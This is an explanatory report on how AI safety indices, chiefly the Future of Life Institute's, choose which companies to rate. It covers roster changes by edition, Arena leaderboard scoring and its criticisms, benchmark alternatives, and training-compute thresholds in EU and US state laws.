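# How AI safety indices choose which companies to rate

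## What a safety index is and whom the main ones rate

An AI safety index is a published comparison that grades AI companies' safety practices against common criteria. Several organisations produce one, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. FLI's AI Safety Index is among the best known. It covered six companies in its first edition, in December 2024, and nine in its fourth, in July 2026.

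The growth matters because people mostly use a scorecard to compare companies. They look at who came last, how the industry is doing on average, and whether one country's companies beat another's, and all of these depend on who is on the list. Press reports such as The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* said that US companies had scored best in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which rated five American-owned companies and three Chinese ones. Seven months later, the headline of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was that inadequate safety is a global problem, since one company each from the United States, China and Europe had failed. The earlier edition could not have supported that conclusion because it rated no European company, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. The European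 company that failed was Mistral, a French company that the institute was grading for the first time.

A company off the list gets no grade at all, and readers easily overlook the gap.

### The FLI roster, edition by edition

A roster is the set of companies that one edition of an index rates, and the inclusion criterion is the rule for choosing them. The FLI roster has grown by one company in each new edition.

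| Edition | Companies | Roster | Indicators | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Zhipu AI, xAI, Meta | 42 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 7 | The same six, plus DeepSeek | 33 | 6 |
| December 2025 | 8 | The same seven, plus Alibaba Cloud | 35 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 9 | The same eight, plus Mistral | 37 | 7 |

Two of the companies have changed names. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, now goes by Z.ai, the name the Future of Life Institute has used since December 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* refers to Elon Musk's xAI as SpaceXAI, but the institute's scorecard keeps the old name. The latest edition of the index listed on the institute's home page is from July 2026.

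No company has left the roster. The institute twice kept a company whose models had fallen below its capability standard (Meta in December 2025 and DeepSeek in July 2026), each time for what it described as one more edition. The roster has grown from six companies to nine, and all three additions are from outside the United States. The five American-owned companies have been there from the start, but they now share the roster with four others instead of one. The average grades for 2024 and 2026 therefore cover rather different groups of companies.

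### How the institute arrives at a grade

The work has four steps: the institute chooses indicators, chooses companies, gathers evidence, and hands that evidence to outside experts for grading.

An indicator is a single practice or result on which companies can differ, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its systems, or whether it publishes its whistleblowing policy. The indicators fall into six domains. In the July 2026 edition these are:

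- risk assessment, meaning the tests that a company and outside experts run on its current models for dangerous capabilities;
- current harms, which takes in safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy and, since 2026, safety incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks, the companies' written policies on severe risk;
- existential safety, or how far a company has prepared for systems that match or exceed human abilities;
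- governance and accountability, including legal structure and protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, from technical disclosure to the company's stance on regulation.

Institute staff gather evidence from company publications, benchmark results and press investigations. They also send each company a survey, which had 85 questions in the first edition and has had about 35 since. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only xAI and Zhipu AI properly engaged with the questions, and companies that did not engage lost one grade step in the communication domain. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. The three companies added since the first edition (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) have never returned the survey, so graders have had only public material on them. The institute cannot check what companies report about themselves, and it assumes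 that official statements are true.

The reviewers are mostly academics, with some people from nonprofits. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know well, and decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converts the letters into points on the US grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' points to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers give a company a B, a B- and a C+ in one domain, the domain score is (3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3) / 3 = 2.67. That counts as a C+, because a B- needs 2.7 and the published grades follow a pattern of rounding down. A small change in points can therefore change the letter, as when OpenAI went from a C+ with 2.31 points in December 2025 to a C with 2.28 in July 2026.

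The six domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so the indicators differ in weight. Safety frameworks has four indicators and information sharing has ten, which gives a framework indicator, on average, two and a half times the weight of an information-sharing indicator. This matters for the choice of companies because a developer that has never published a safety framework could lose a sixth of its possible score.

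Reviewers grade every company against the same absolute standards, regardless of its size or home country. Adding Mistral should therefore change only ranks and averages, not other companies' grades. But some indirect influence on those grades is hard to rule out, because reviewers see all the companies' evidence side by side and the panel's membership changes between editions.

The Future of Life Institute holds all the companies it rates to a single standard. For the first edition of its index, it considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, on the argument that large companies at the frontier ought to meet the highest standards. It dropped the idea for simplicity and reported that the ranking would have been the same. In the July 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute conceded that its method was rather Western-centric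 and might lower the scores of Chinese companies, since the indicators reward voluntary self-governance and public disclosure. From the next edition on, reviewers received a summary of Chinese regulation with the evidence.

### The terms that selection rules use

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, though each index and law defines the term differently. Companies that aim for the frontier but haven't released anything can be hard to classify. The institute left out Safe Superintelligence Inc. in July 2025 because the company had released nothing.

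*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Some lawmakers use it to decide which developers a rule should cover, because a company can estimate it before anyone tests what the model can do.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Reviewers for the first edition of the FLI index criticised Meta for releasing its models' weights, arguing that malicious users could easily remove the safeguards. If they are right, an index may still have reason to rate a developer somewhat behind the frontier, because this risk has little to do with a model's leaderboard rank.

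A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. Companies' names for it include "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, which also requires the policy to justify why the company's practices keep risk at an acceptable level. A typical framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for, what level of capability triggers extra safeguards, and when it would pause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, also lists a timetable for testing, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a procedure for revising the policy. It notes that the policies differ a good deal. For instance, those of NVIDIA and Cohere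 emphasise risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic ones.

Many of these documents exist because of the *Seoul commitments*, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily at a summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards at high levels of risk, and conditions for halting development if they could not manage the risk. All six companies on the first FLI roster had signed, but by December 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework.

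### Other raters

Three other projects grade AI companies on related matters. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scores only safety frameworks; Stelling and colleagues carried out its most detailed published assessment. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades how much developers disclose about their models, which is distinct from safety because a company can be open about a dangerous product. AI Lab Watch, a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, grades what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025.

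| Rater | Run by | What it grades | Companies covered | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's framework ratings | SaferAI | Published safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | 12 | Signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Disclosure, not safety as such | 10 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 13 in 2025 | Prominent developers; in 2024, those that agreed to submit a report |
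| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Measures against catastrophic risk | Google DeepMind and Meta among others; not the whole FLI roster | Leading AI companies, at the author's discretion |

SaferAI rates twelve companies and the July 2026 FLI index rates nine, but only five appear on both lists: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. SaferAI also rates Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA, none of which the FLI index has ever covered. Only the FLI index covers Z.ai (Zhipu), DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the four companies on its list from outside the United States. According to Stelling and colleagues, Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but then published no framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

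Raters that cover the same companies can rank them differently. SaferAI places Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, whereas the FLI index and AI Lab Watch both put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project measures. SaferAI gives credit only for explicit commitments in a company's framework, and Meta's is more specific than Google DeepMind's about how threats might unfold. The other two also count safety research and reports on individual models. A difference in rank between two indices may therefore come from what they grade rather than which companies they cover.

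The projects are also not fully independent of one another. The FLI index takes the structure of its safety-framework domain from SaferAI and part of its evidence on technical safety research from AI Lab Watch. AI Lab Watch does not cover every company that FLI rates, so institute staff had to find the missing companies' research themselves, as they would for any company that no other project tracks.

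### What a selection rule has to settle

The makers of these lists seldom say explicitly whether an index is meant to cover the most dangerous developers, the most used, the most representative, or those with something to grade.

The answers lead to different rosters. An index of the most dangerous developers would choose companies mainly by capability, with some allowance for open-weight release, and would need to account for companies that keep their strongest models private. An index of the most used developers would choose them by number of customers or revenue, and Microsoft's absence from the FLI roster would then look odd. A representative index would need a company from each major region, even if the best one there is well behind the leaders.

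Rating only companies that have something to grade is the easiest rule to apply, but it has the most awkward side effect, because it leaves out the least careful developers. Cohere kept its Seoul promise and came last in SaferAI's ratings, with 8 per cent. Mistral and Zhipu did not keep theirs, so they received no score. The rule is still reasonable for a rater that wants to compare documents.

FLI has always chosen companies for its index based on both capability and global representation, though mainly on capability. For the first edition, the institute picked companies that it expected to build the most powerful models by 2025, and it said it included Zhipu AI to represent leading companies globally.

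## Selecting by model capability

The Future of Life Institute has worded its capability rule differently in every edition. The rule became more specific in the second and third editions, and the fourth restored some of the discretion that the third had removed.

For its December 2024 index, the Future of Life Institute chose companies by their "anticipated capability to build the most powerful models by 2025". The institute did not explain how it made this forecast, but the forecast held up fairly well. *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), a briefing from the bank MUFG, reproduces old rankings from Arena (formerly LMArena), a website that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In June 2024, while the institute was gathering evidence, the top ten models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and 01.AI, a Chinese company that the index has never covered.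 By April 2025, four of the institute's six companies had a model in the top ten, including xAI and Meta, which a selection based on the June 2024 ranking would have missed.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute replaced the forecast with a requirement that a company have deployed models that performed competitively on public benchmarks. It did not name the benchmarks or define "competitive". The rule excluded Safe Superintelligence Inc., which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 and which had not released a model. Leaving out such a company is practical, since nobody can run safety benchmarks on a model that isn't available. But reviewers could still ask about its legal structure, whistleblowing policy and plans for superintelligence, none of which depend on a release.

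For its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute selected companies using the ten best-performing language models on LMArena's leaderboard overview on 8 October 2025, and linked to an archived copy. It listed seven companies as qualifying on that basis (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai) and kept Meta as an exception.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute again used the Arena leaderboard, as it stood on 11 April, but also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier systems and whether North America, Europe and Asia each had a company on the list. Arena's staff supplied historical rankings showing how long each company had stayed near the top. The rule no longer includes a numerical cutoff, although the institute's remarks about DeepSeek mention a top ten. The institute does not explain how it weighed the considerations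 against each other, so readers cannot work out the roster from the archived leaderboard.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Users can also compare two named models, but those votes do not count towards the ranking.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena then discards conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering (under 4 per cent of votes), thins out prompts that many people submit (about 10 per cent), and removes voters whose choices look arbitrary.

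The next step is to turn the remaining votes into scores. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives each AI model a single number, its score R. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes. A model that leads by 100 points wins 64 per cent of votes, and one that leads by 400 wins 91 per cent.

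Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 64 of 100 against model C. A is then rated about 70 points above B, and B about 100 points above C. That puts A about 170 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would win 73 per cent of votes between them, even though voters have never compared the two. Arena can rank hundreds of models this way without matching every pair.

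Now suppose that A and C are also compared directly, and A wins only 65 votes out of 100. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so the software picks the scores that make the observed votes most likely. These scores put A 50 points above B, and B 79 points above C. A's lead over B has shrunk by 20 points, although nobody has cast another vote between A and B. A model's score depends partly on which other models it has been compared with.

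LMArena published the ranking software, which also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each score and can adjust for the style of the answers. The software gives extra weight to votes on models that have appeared in few comparisons.

Finally, Arena turns the scores into ranks. Until November 2025, models whose intervals overlapped could share a rank. Since then, Arena has given each model a separate rank, in order of score, and shown the uncertainty as a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. If the scores in the example were each accurate to within 30 points, A and B would both have a spread of 1 to 2, and C's best and worst ranks would both be 3.

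The gaps between the top models are small. On 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) gave the first model on its text leaderboard 1,526 points and the fifteenth 1,491. These scores imply that the first would beat the fifteenth in 55 per cent of votes.

### What "top ten" leaves open

A "top ten" rule needs to specify whether it counts models or companies. One company can have several models in the top ten, so the two methods can produce very different lists of companies.

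MUFG's copy of the ranking covers 8 April 2026, three days before the institute's second snapshot. The ranking at the first snapshot, on 8 October 2025, can be estimated by taking Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026, which still includes the older models, and removing every model added after the snapshot. The result is only approximate, because later votes and changes of method have moved the scores. The table shows which companies had a model in the top ten on five dates, and how many places each held.

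| Date | Companies with a model in Arena's top ten |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI 4, Google 4, Anthropic 1, 01.AI 1 |
| April 2025 | Google 3, OpenAI 3, xAI 2, Meta 1, DeepSeek 1 |
| 8 October 2025 (reconstructed) | Anthropic 4, OpenAI 4, Google 1, Alibaba 1 |
| 8 April 2026 | Google 3, xAI 3, Anthropic 2, OpenAI 2 |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic 5, Google 3, Meta 2 |

Only Google appears on all five dates. A strict ten-model rule would have dropped Anthropic in April 2025, a few months before it came first in the index's second edition, and OpenAI in November 2026. Z.ai, which the index has included from the start, appears on none of the five dates.

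For October 2025, the reconstruction puts DeepSeek's best model about 13th, Z.ai's about 14th and xAI's about 20th, yet the institute counted all three companies as qualifying. Shared ranks may explain much of this. AIGazine (2025) reported Arena's early-October scores for open models: 1,422 for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, 1,419 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 1,418 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A four-point lead means winning 50.6 per cent of votes, so a rule under which one of these three models qualified its developer could hardly exclude the other two developers. While Arena allowed models to share ranks, the top ten could include well over ten models. Arena ended shared ranks on 14 November 2025, between the institute's two snapshots (LMArena, 2026), so "top ten" was a narrower group in April 2026 than in October 2025.

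The April ranking is harder to reconcile with the roster. Z.ai's best model was 14th and Alibaba's was 15th, but the institute described only DeepSeek as falling short. Counting the top ten companies instead of models doesn't explain the roster either. Ordered by their best model, the first ten companies on 8 April were Anthropic, Google, xAI, OpenAI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Baidu and Xiaomi, and the last four have never been on the roster. The institute most likely included Z.ai and Alibaba because of past rankings, since both had qualified in October.

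Meta's position depended on its new model, Muse Spark, which Arena added to the text leaderboard on 9 April, two days before the snapshot. On 8 April, Meta had no model in the top forty. Muse Spark probably entered in the top ten, because in November it was still ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which had been fifth on 8 April. That would explain why Meta needed an exception in December 2025 but not in July 2026.

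The choice of snapshot date also helped DeepSeek in October and hurt it in April. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp joined the leaderboard on 8 October 2025, the day of the first snapshot, and DeepSeek V4 joined on 23 April 2026, twelve days after the second.

A company's rank also depends on the category, because Arena ranks models separately for coding, mathematics, expert questions and other uses. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High tied at 1,527 points on the coding list of 14 May 2026 (Arena, 2026), but they were eight places apart on the general list five weeks earlier. Another of Arena's late-2026 lists has models from OpenAI, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI between 11th and 15th place, and none of those companies is in the top fifteen for general text. The institute has not said which category it used in 2026, though the general text list seems most likely.

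### Criticism of Arena as a measure

The best-known critique is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They examined about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

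Private testing matters because every score contains some luck. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points (one standard error), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between first and fifth place on the November 2026 leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also found that the large companies received more data from Arena. They estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. Training on this data can help a company's models do well on Arena in particular. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

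Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's figures. They defend private testing by arguing that companies try out many versions anyway, and that doing so on a public site gives users some influence over which ones the companies choose. Arena lists scores only for versions that the company releases. Since September 2025, if it tested a model anonymously, it has also marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. This is a good remedy if there are many new votes, because luck in the earlier test doesn't affect them, but it doesn't address unequal access to data.

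In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the software developer Simon Willison recounts, Meta released a different version to the public. In November 2026, the released version ranked 255th out of 422 models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 91st. An index that applied a top-ten rule in April 2025 would have included Meta because of a model that the public could not use.

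The leaderboard is also less reliable for new models, which have few votes. A University of Michigan study that compared several ranking systems found Bradley-Terry accurate only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons; otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was (Michigan Engineering, 2025). Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results. In July 2025, Arena began giving extra weight to models with few comparisons to address the imbalance, but it acknowledges that this also widens the margins of error. Whether a company qualifies often depends on a new model. For example, GLM-4.6 had been on the leaderboard for five days when the institute took its October snapshot.

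Arena looks for faults in its own data. In May 2026 it reported that, in one new type of comparison, voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It now corrects for both biases. Arena also has a commercial interest, because it began selling evaluations to AI developers in September 2025 and the companies it ranks can be its customers.

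An error of 10 or 20 points can change whether a company near the cut-off is selected, but it seldom matters for a company with several models near the top. Most of the disputed cases in the index's history (Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta) have been near the cut-off.

Even a perfectly accurate Arena score would measure what users like. Arena describes its text leaderboard as showing which model is best at everyday chat. The index's risk assessment domain covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a model could be very good at helping with those without being pleasant to talk to.

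### What other rankings would select

The main alternatives combine the results of standard tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one scale, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, publishes a similar index.

Epoch AI's scores can give quite a different picture of who is at the frontier from Arena's rankings. Among models from the spring of 2026, Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max 153.2, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 152.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 149.7 and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta 148.9. DeepSeek and xAI released their models a week apart in April, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Earlier that month, xAI held three of the top ten places on Arena, while DeepSeek, which had not yet released V4, held none of the top forty. If the institute had used Epoch's scores and a cut-off two weeks later, it would have had no reason to treat DeepSeek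 as an exception and xAI as a clear member.

The two approaches disagreed about OpenAI too. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on Epoch's index that month, passing the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on Arena's text leaderboard since September but was outside the top fifteen a week after that report. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), ranked Google's model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The leading companies were Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch's index; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on Artificial Analysis's; and Google, Meta and Anthropic on Arena's.

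Developers can train for the well-known tests in a benchmark index, and somebody has to choose which tests to include. But benchmarks have one clear advantage over Arena when choosing companies for a safety index, because difficult technical tasks are closer to the capabilities that could cause severe harm. An institute could make its rule more reliable by admitting any company near the top of either kind of ranking.

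Some compilers choose companies without a formal rule. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a note on its dataset of AI companies, states that the dataset has no formal criteria and prioritizes developers that are near the frontier or commercially significant. AI Lab Watch also relied on its author's judgment. This approach keeps the selection from depending on one leaderboard's rankings on a particular day, but it leaves an excluded company with no criteria to cite if it disputes the decision.

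### The exceptions for Meta and DeepSeek

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute kept Meta in its index for "one additional iteration in recognition of its sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". In July 2026 it did the same for DeepSeek, in almost the same words.

Keeping companies that have slipped down a leaderboard lets readers follow them from one edition to the next, as the institute wants. Meta, for example, scored 1.10 in December 2025, when it was included by exception, and 1.32 in July 2026, when it had risen from sixth place to fourth. A strict rule would have excluded it in December, leaving no score to compare with July's. Companies that have slipped also still have users, and their open-weight models stay in circulation.

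Timing strengthens the case for DeepSeek. V4 came too late for the selection but well before 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the edition's grades cover a period in which DeepSeek had a much newer model. DeepSeek might have qualified with V4, depending on how one reads the rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best Arena scores in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google, 1,481 for OpenAI, 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. V4-Pro scored 1,458 in November, after DeepSeek had updated it. That is above the March score of Alibaba, which was selected without an exception. Stanford HAI counted DeepSeek in the top tier even before V4.

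The argument against this treatment is that only companies already on the roster receive it. In April 2026, ByteDance ranked 18th on Arena, Moonshot AI 25th and Baidu 28th. All three were ahead of DeepSeek on the institute's own measure, but of the four it rated only DeepSeek. The stated reason, investment in superintelligence research, doesn't distinguish the cases very well, because it also applies to Safe Superintelligence Inc., which exists to do that research.

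The exceptions also seem unnecessary under the rule's own text. Since December 2025, the rule has covered companies that once deployed the most capable models and are still investing in new ones. Meta and DeepSeek both fit that description, since each had a model in Arena's top ten in April 2025. Read literally, the rule would let both stay for as long as they kept investing, without a time-limited extension.

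Keeping companies that are already rated seems the better policy for an index published twice a year, because the top ten changes so often. It would be fairer if the institute made this a written rule for all companies, for instance that a company stays until it has missed the cut in two consecutive editions, and admitted newcomers at the same cut-off. DeepSeek has now had its extra edition. It had no model in the top fifteen of Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, and Z.ai and Alibaba would still represent Asia without it, so it will be clear from the next edition whether the institute enforces the time limit.

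### The model that qualifies and the model that reviewers grade

A company qualifies for an index through one model, but reviewers may judge it on another. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute evaluated the flagship models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek R1.

R1 dates from January 2025. By the October snapshot DeepSeek had released V3.1, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, and V3.2-Exp is the company's best model in the reconstructed ranking. DeepSeek therefore seems to have qualified because of V3.2-Exp but received its D+ for current harms partly because of the much older R1. The institute doesn't explain why it used R1, though R1 was far better known and outside testers had had longer to examine it. It would be a mistake to read the D+ as a grade for DeepSeek's latest work.

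The list has no Meta model because it covers only the seven companies that met the capability standard. The mismatch is milder for OpenAI, whose GPT-5 made the reconstructed top ten but ranked below two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

The institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 8 November 2025. By 26 November, Arena had added Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, so four of the eight companies had a newer flagship before the grades came out. Some delay is unavoidable under any selection rule, but the institute could at least name both the model that qualified each company and the model that the reviewers graded.

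### Models that never reach a leaderboard

Arena can rank only the models that developers give it. For most of the index's history that was a small limitation, because companies released their best models fairly soon after building them. In 2026 they did so less reliably.

The Future of Life Institute opens the July 2026 edition of its index with Mythos, an Anthropic system, to show how dangerous AI had become. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to it. Arena's log of new models, which runs to late October 2026, has no entry for Mythos, so the system played no part in the institute's measure of who was at the frontier. The log does include Fable 5, the successor with added safeguards, which was entered on 10 June. The US Commerce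 Department ordered Fable 5's suspension within days of its release.

None of this affected Anthropic's place, because its public models were already at the top. The rule would miss a company that kept its strongest systems for its own staff or a few customers and released only modest ones or none. A threshold for training compute could catch such a company, but only if someone outside it knew how much compute it had used.

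The institute regards internal use as a safety matter. Its survey has three questions on internal deployment, and one of its indicators covers how companies monitor and control their models during internal use. But it sends the survey only to companies on the roster, so a developer that had deployed nothing to the public would never receive it.

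## Selecting by compute, revenue or users

A company that doesn't release its models never appears on a leaderboard, but it can still have legal duties. California's law on frontier AI applies as soon as a developer starts training a large enough model, whether or not it releases the result. The EU, New York and Illinois have also passed laws whose coverage depends on how much computation goes into training.

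None of the main safety indices selects companies by training compute. The Future of Life Institute uses the new laws only when grading. For the July 2026 edition, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant EU and state provisions as background. But the legal thresholds can be used to work out which companies an index would rate if it selected them by size.

### The legal thresholds

| Law | Training compute | Second test | Status in early December 2026 |
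|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can designate other models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Enacted; main duties start in January 2028 |

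For scale, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the American one.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses "systemic risk", unless its provider can show that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

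The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. That figure would be too low to help in choosing which companies to rate, because Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above it by May 2025.

California's law has two tiers. AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

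A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly tell the state about risks from using its models internally. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*.

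New York and Illinois largely copied these definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original law defined a large developer by its computing costs, but the amendment uses California's revenue threshold instead. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois's thresholds are "materially identical" to those in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers from January 2028.

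There is no equivalent number at the federal level. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, an executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models but left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. The state laws, according to the same article, apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based.

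### Which developers pass

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from twelve developers. The table gives the largest numerical estimate for each developer and also includes DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are on the FLI roster but not on Epoch's list. The DeepSeek figure comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Estimated FLOP | Epoch's confidence | On the July 2026 FLI roster |
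|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | High, but preliminary | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low | Yes |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | High | No |
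| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High | No |
| Aramco | Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low | No |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | High | No |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Treated as known | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Not stated | Yes |

On these figures, an index with a 10^25 threshold would keep seven of FLI's nine companies. It would drop Alibaba and DeepSeek and add the five developers marked "No". Some results are close. Inflection reported almost exactly 10^25, while the EU's presumption requires more than that. Epoch identified 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Alibaba or DeepSeek could also have crossed it since mid-2025.

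Under this rule, Mistral could also have been in the first edition of the FLI index instead of the fourth, because Mistral Large, from February 2024, took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The rule would also have given a clearer reason to include Z.ai. Its GLM-4 model passed the threshold in January 2024, according to an estimate that Epoch considers precise, whereas the company was not in Arena's top ten on any of the five dates examined above.

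At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the list shrinks to xAI and perhaps Anthropic, because Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Several of the most important models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

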